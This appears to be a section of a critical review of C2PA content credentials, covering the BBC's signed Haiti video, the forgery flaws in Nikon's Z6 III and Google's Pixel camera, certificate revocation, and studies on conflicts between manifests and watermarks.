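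A validator could easily reject a file whose hash covers nothing. Partial exclusions are harder to handle because, as Buchanan points out, changing a few well-chosen bytes can sometimes change a picture's whole appearance. He first meant to recommend abolishing exclusions, which is close to Golaszewski and colleagues' demand that the credential protect the entire file. He changed his mind because of the PNG format. Each section of a PNG file includes a short checksum of its contents, which software must correct after inserting the signature, and the signature cannot easily cover a number that depends on it.

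Buchanan now proposes that C2PA list the bytes a signer may exclude in each file format and require validators to reject any other exclusions. The list would include a PNG checksum, and C2PA would have to decide whether to add a phone's GPS position.

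## Whether it is true: genuine signers, false content and AI-generated media

A credential can name the right signer, match an intact file and carry a correct time even when the file depicts something that never happened. C2PA does not claim otherwise, but supporters often promote content credentials as an answer to AI-generated fakes.

### A broadcaster signs a doctored soundtrack

In March 2024, BBC News began attaching content credentials to pictures and videos that its fact-checking team, BBC Verify, had examined. According to BBC News' *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*, the feature "confirms where an image or video has come from" and how journalists checked that it was authentic. PetaPixel's *BBC Embraces Content Credentials to Verify Images* (2024) covered an early example, a video of an incident at a cemetery in Haiti.

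On 28 March the BBC published a correction. Some of the gunfire on the soundtrack came from an older, unrelated video, and a social media user had added it. The BBC muted that passage and revised its commentary.

Krawetz criticised the BBC's credentials that month in *IEEE, BBC, and C2PA*. In *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* he listed the problem as "BBC authenticated a forgery", presumably referring to the Haiti video. He suggested that the vetting staff lacked training and that the BBC was too eager to promote C2PA. The BBC's correction does not name the person who pointed out the gunfire, so it is unclear whether Krawetz prompted the correction.

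The credential was genuine, although part of the soundtrack was fake. Unlike a camera's manifest, it also included a human judgement. BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* describes a plan to build the journalists' verification work into the published file. Here the journalists were wrong, and the signature attached the BBC's name to their mistake. An unsigned news report could have contained the same error. The signature makes the error harder to withdraw, though, because the BBC could correct its own page but not the copies people had already saved.

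### A camera signs a picture it did not take

Nikon added C2PA to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode, which blends a new shot with a picture already on the memory card. The camera signed the result without confirming that it had taken the stored picture.

Horshack first used the flaw to get a signature on a photograph taken with a camera that lacks C2PA. He then did the same with an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was a direct digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He didn't need to extract the signing key, because the Z6 III signed the images itself.

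Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but existing users could keep signing if they did not connect their cameras to Nikon's cloud. Later that month Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Honest photographers lost their credentials too, and Nikon warned them that those credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

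Revocation only works if validators check for it. CAI's software could do so, but PetaPixel reported that the available validation tools left the check off by default. With the check on, Horshack's pictures correctly failed. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted his files. Horshack thought Nikon had done all it could, and asked the developers of c2patool to make the check standard.

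The file on which Adobe's validator and Verifieddit disagreed in 2026 was an AI image that he had signed this way. Golaszewski and colleagues add that neither validator mentioned the revocation, so even Verifieddit's users, who got the right verdict, did not learn the reason for it. The team dates the revocation to November 2025, but in its summary of 23 April 2026 it places the test "over six months later", which fits PetaPixel's September account better.

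C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. Validators can only check by asking the issuer about a particular certificate, which can reveal to the issuer that someone is examining a file signed with it. The team would prefer validators to download a list of all revoked certificates and search it themselves. That seems better for security and also for privacy, because the issuer would not learn which certificate the validator was checking.

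In July 2024, Krawetz claimed that a revoked certificate is always valid under C2PA's rules. He relied on C2PA's statement that manifests "can be validated indefinitely" even if the credentials behind them are later revoked. He overstated the point, since the same document allows a revocation to apply to some signatures and not others, depending on their timestamps. But he was close to right about what users of most validators would see.

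### A phone signs whatever its owner supplies

The Nikon flaw was a mistake in one camera feature. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) chose to attack what he considered the strongest implementation, Google's Pixel Camera app. The app has C2PA's higher assurance level, which Google says mobile apps can currently reach only on Android. On 25 August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from the app.

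A Pixel phone keeps its signing keys in a security chip that does not release them. Before Google's servers issue a certificate, the phone must show that its start-up software is locked and unmodified and that it has the latest security update. An attacker who takes over the phone through a flaw in the running system changes none of these things, so the phone still passes. The attacker can't copy the keys but can make the chip sign any data, and the chip doesn't check whether the data came from the camera's sensor.

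Buchanan first used a hardware attack. By the time he published, publicly available software tools gave the same control over fully updated Pixels. Google can fix software flaws, but Buchanan argues it can't realistically fix the hardware weakness in phones people already own. His original method stopped working on a cheap Samsung phone after an update, but it still worked on Pixels.

Buchanan writes that he had reported the problems to the companies concerned at least 90 days earlier. He also uploaded a video that YouTube labelled as captured with a camera, although it was not. Google apparently removed the label the same day, and he replaced the video with another. Removing the label does not stop the affected phones from signing more fakes.

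### Provenance as a defence against AI-generated media

The argument that provenance can protect people from AI-generated fakes depends on four premises:

1. AI tools label their output.
2. The labels survive sharing.
3. Cameras sign only what their sensors saw.
4. Viewers read a credential correctly.

Supporters sometimes confuse two uses of credentials, exposing fakes and vouching for real pictures. Exposing fakes requires nearly every AI tool to label its output, because a liar can use any tool that doesn't. Vouching for real pictures requires reliable cameras only for people who want to be believed, and they have a reason to keep their credentials intact. This second aim is more modest and easier to defend. Quinn (2025), who directs the IPTC, favours it in his slides under the heading "Proving what's real is easier than detecting what's fake".

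**AI tools label their output.** Krawetz's forgeries do not test this premise, since they do not show how many AI companies label what their tools produce. A survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, cited in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, is more relevant. It found adequate watermarking in 38% of AI image generators and C2PA-style labelling in 18%. People who run an open model on their own computers can also turn labelling off. Nemecek and colleagues turned off the watermark built into Stable Diffusion XL so that it would not interfere with their experiment.

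Legislators are trying to raise these figures. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to mark such content in machine-readable form from 2 August 2026, although the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market more time. California moved the start of its AI Transparency Act to 2 August 2026 as well. These laws will do little to stop a forger who runs a modified model at home.

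On much of the internet, C2PA labels don't survive sharing, even when nobody forges anything. IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?* acknowledges that a manifest is easier to remove than a watermark. Krawetz reported in *Problems with C2PA and LinkedIn* (June 2024) that LinkedIn re-encodes every picture, so the copy that a user downloads has no manifest. LinkedIn displays some of the credential's contents beside the picture, but viewers can't check them against the original.

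Bray, in *C2PA Investigations* (2025), calls himself a fan of C2PA but had great difficulty finding a single online photograph made and credentialed with commercial products. A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence against a picture. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that people or platforms may treat it as evidence anyway, which would hurt honest photographers whose files had lost their credentials on a social network. A 2025 amendment to California's law bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, starting in January 2027.

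Cameras can sign images that their sensors never captured. Horshack and Buchanan each got a genuine product to do this. Their examples do not show that most signed photographs are false, and nobody has measured how often such forgeries circulate. But a camera's signature can't settle a dispute if one of the parties had the means and the motive to forge it.

Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication*, published in January 2026, similarly found that high-confidence results are not feasible when conventional offline devices, including many cameras, add the provenance. It called for secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a device's hardware. Buchanan's forgery suggests that protecting the key this way is not enough, because the Pixel already kept its key in a protected area and he did not need to remove it. The protection would have to cover the whole path from the sensor to the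 signature.

Even a perfect camera would sign a photograph of a screen displaying an AI image. The credential would be accurate, since the camera did photograph the screen. Buchanan expects forgers to turn to methods like this if Apple's rumoured provenance system makes the easier attacks harder.

The demonstrations weaken the premise that viewers read a credential correctly, but they can't refute it, because Krawetz tested software, not people. They do show that even a careful reader may get bad information. In June 2024 Krawetz posted an unaltered AI-generated picture of a goldfish on LinkedIn. He had made it on 7 June, but LinkedIn gave the date as 29 February, when the signing certificate first became valid. When he posted a complete forgery with a self-signed certificate, LinkedIn displayed neither a credential nor a warning.

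Microsoft found general confusion about what provenance methods are for and where they fail. It is especially concerned about "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to retouch one corner of the sky in the genuine photograph of the flooded bridge. The tool records the edit accurately and signs the result. If a website reduces this record to "AI was used", viewers may dismiss the flood as a fabrication, although every statement in the credential is true. Microsoft recommends showing where a picture was edited and, when possible, a thumbnail of the earlier version. It also recommends that public validators consider displaying only high-confidence results.

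### Accountability, cost and removal

Defenders of C2PA can accept all three cases and reply that a credential was only meant to establish who is responsible. Andy Parsons, who leads CAI, made this point by saying that the credential guarantees that an item came from the BBC, whether it is a photograph or an AI illustration, according to Lemos's *Content Credentials Technology Verifies Image, Video Authenticity*.

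The reply works well for the Haiti video, where viewers knew whom to blame and the BBC issued a correction under its own name. It works less well for cameras, because the signature on the pug picture pointed to a Nikon camera and the one on Buchanan's pointed to Google's app, but neither company had made the false pictures. Such a credential identifies the company that should fix the product but not the forger, and these forgers are known only because they came forward.

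The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on content credentials in January 2025. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the agencies accept that C2PA strengthens attribution but caution that it depends on wide adoption and can't stop legitimate signers from making misleading statements. Golaszewski and colleagues, who include an NSA employee, are more negative. They call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They also criticise some of its advocates for overstating what it can do.

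Another defence is that C2PA is useful even if it can't prevent lying. Bray described the aim as "making it harder for liars to lie", as IPTC (2025) reported, and he expected the faults to be fixed gradually. This is a reasonable standard, since few security measures stop everyone. Horshack needed a particular camera and a good understanding of Nikon's file format, which would put off most people who want to post a fake.

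Once somebody publishes a forging tool, though, later forgers need much less skill, and they may have weeks or months before a patch arrives. Buchanan also points out that governments and phone-forensics companies keep private collections of unpatched flaws. C2PA may therefore deter casual liars while giving better-funded ones a more convincing way to lie. How much that matters depends on what a viewer takes the credential to prove. The extra effort of forging one is probably enough protection for a holiday picture, but not for evidence of a war crime.

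The third defence is that C2PA and its members can remove bad signers. Nikon acted within weeks, to its credit. But the removal had little effect on users of validators that did not check for it, and it invalidated the credentials of photographers who had done nothing wrong. A similar recall for the Pixel would affect far more people. Companies may hesitate to order one, especially for a popular product. Microsoft recommends regular updates to trust lists after security incidents, and certificates that accurately state how secure a device is. Both would help, but only after someone has discovered the forgery.

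### When a credential and a watermark disagree

The defenders' most technical reply is that credentials do not have to work alone. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself, so it can survive when a website removes the manifest. If an AI company adds both credentials and a watermark, a forger has to defeat two systems.

Nemecek and colleagues tested what happens when a C2PA manifest and a watermark contradict each other. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and embedded a 256-bit watermark in them with Meta's Pixel Seal tool. They then signed copies with two different manifests. One labeled the picture as AI-generated. The other recorded only an edit in a photo program and omitted the field that identifies AI-generated content, which C2PA does not require.

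Copies with the second manifest passed C2PA's cryptographic checks, and the watermark detector correctly identified the same copies as AI-generated. The two checks run independently, so a viewer who used only a C2PA validator would not learn of the contradiction. The researchers call such a picture an "authenticated fake". They know of no deployed service that compares the two results.

Their remedy is a joint check that flags any picture whose manifest does not mention AI but whose pixels contain an AI watermark. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including versions that the team had compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot before signing.

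That perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The detector reported a watermark when it recovered more than 192 of the 256 bits (75%). Random guessing would get 128 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8 bits. The threshold is therefore eight standard deviations above chance, so an unmarked picture should almost never reach it. Keeping the watermark in the picture is the difficult part, and the team tested that against ordinary processing but not deliberate removal.

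The test also did not measure whether the joint check can tell real pictures from fake ones. All the pictures came from the same AI-generated set, and the check only had to identify each one's combination of manifest and watermark. The researchers note that a forger who removes the watermark leaves an "observable absence", but an honest photograph has no AI watermark either, so its absence gives a viewer no reason for suspicion. Other studies that the team cites show that many kinds of invisible watermark can be removed.

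Because the manifests were self-signed, the experiment shows that C2PA's format permits the contradiction, but not that a signer on the trust list would produce it. That possibility is more plausible because Buchanan obtained a trusted camera signature for an AI picture. The joint check would catch a picture like his only if the AI tool had added a watermark, the watermark had survived, and the validator had the right detector.

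C2PA lets a validator use a watermark to find a stored copy of a file's manifest, and Microsoft would make more use of this option. If a forger replaced the manifest with one that did not mention AI, the validator could still find the stored original and show that the two histories differ. Microsoft considers combining manifests with watermarks the best way to get high-confidence results. It rejects fingerprinting for that purpose but sees a use for it in manual investigations.

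The proposal still depends on AI companies adding the watermark and on the public being able to check for it. Microsoft warns that public detectors invite "oracle attacks", in which a forger keeps adjusting a picture and testing it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. It suggests safeguards such as using several watermarks or unique keys before opening a detector to everyone.
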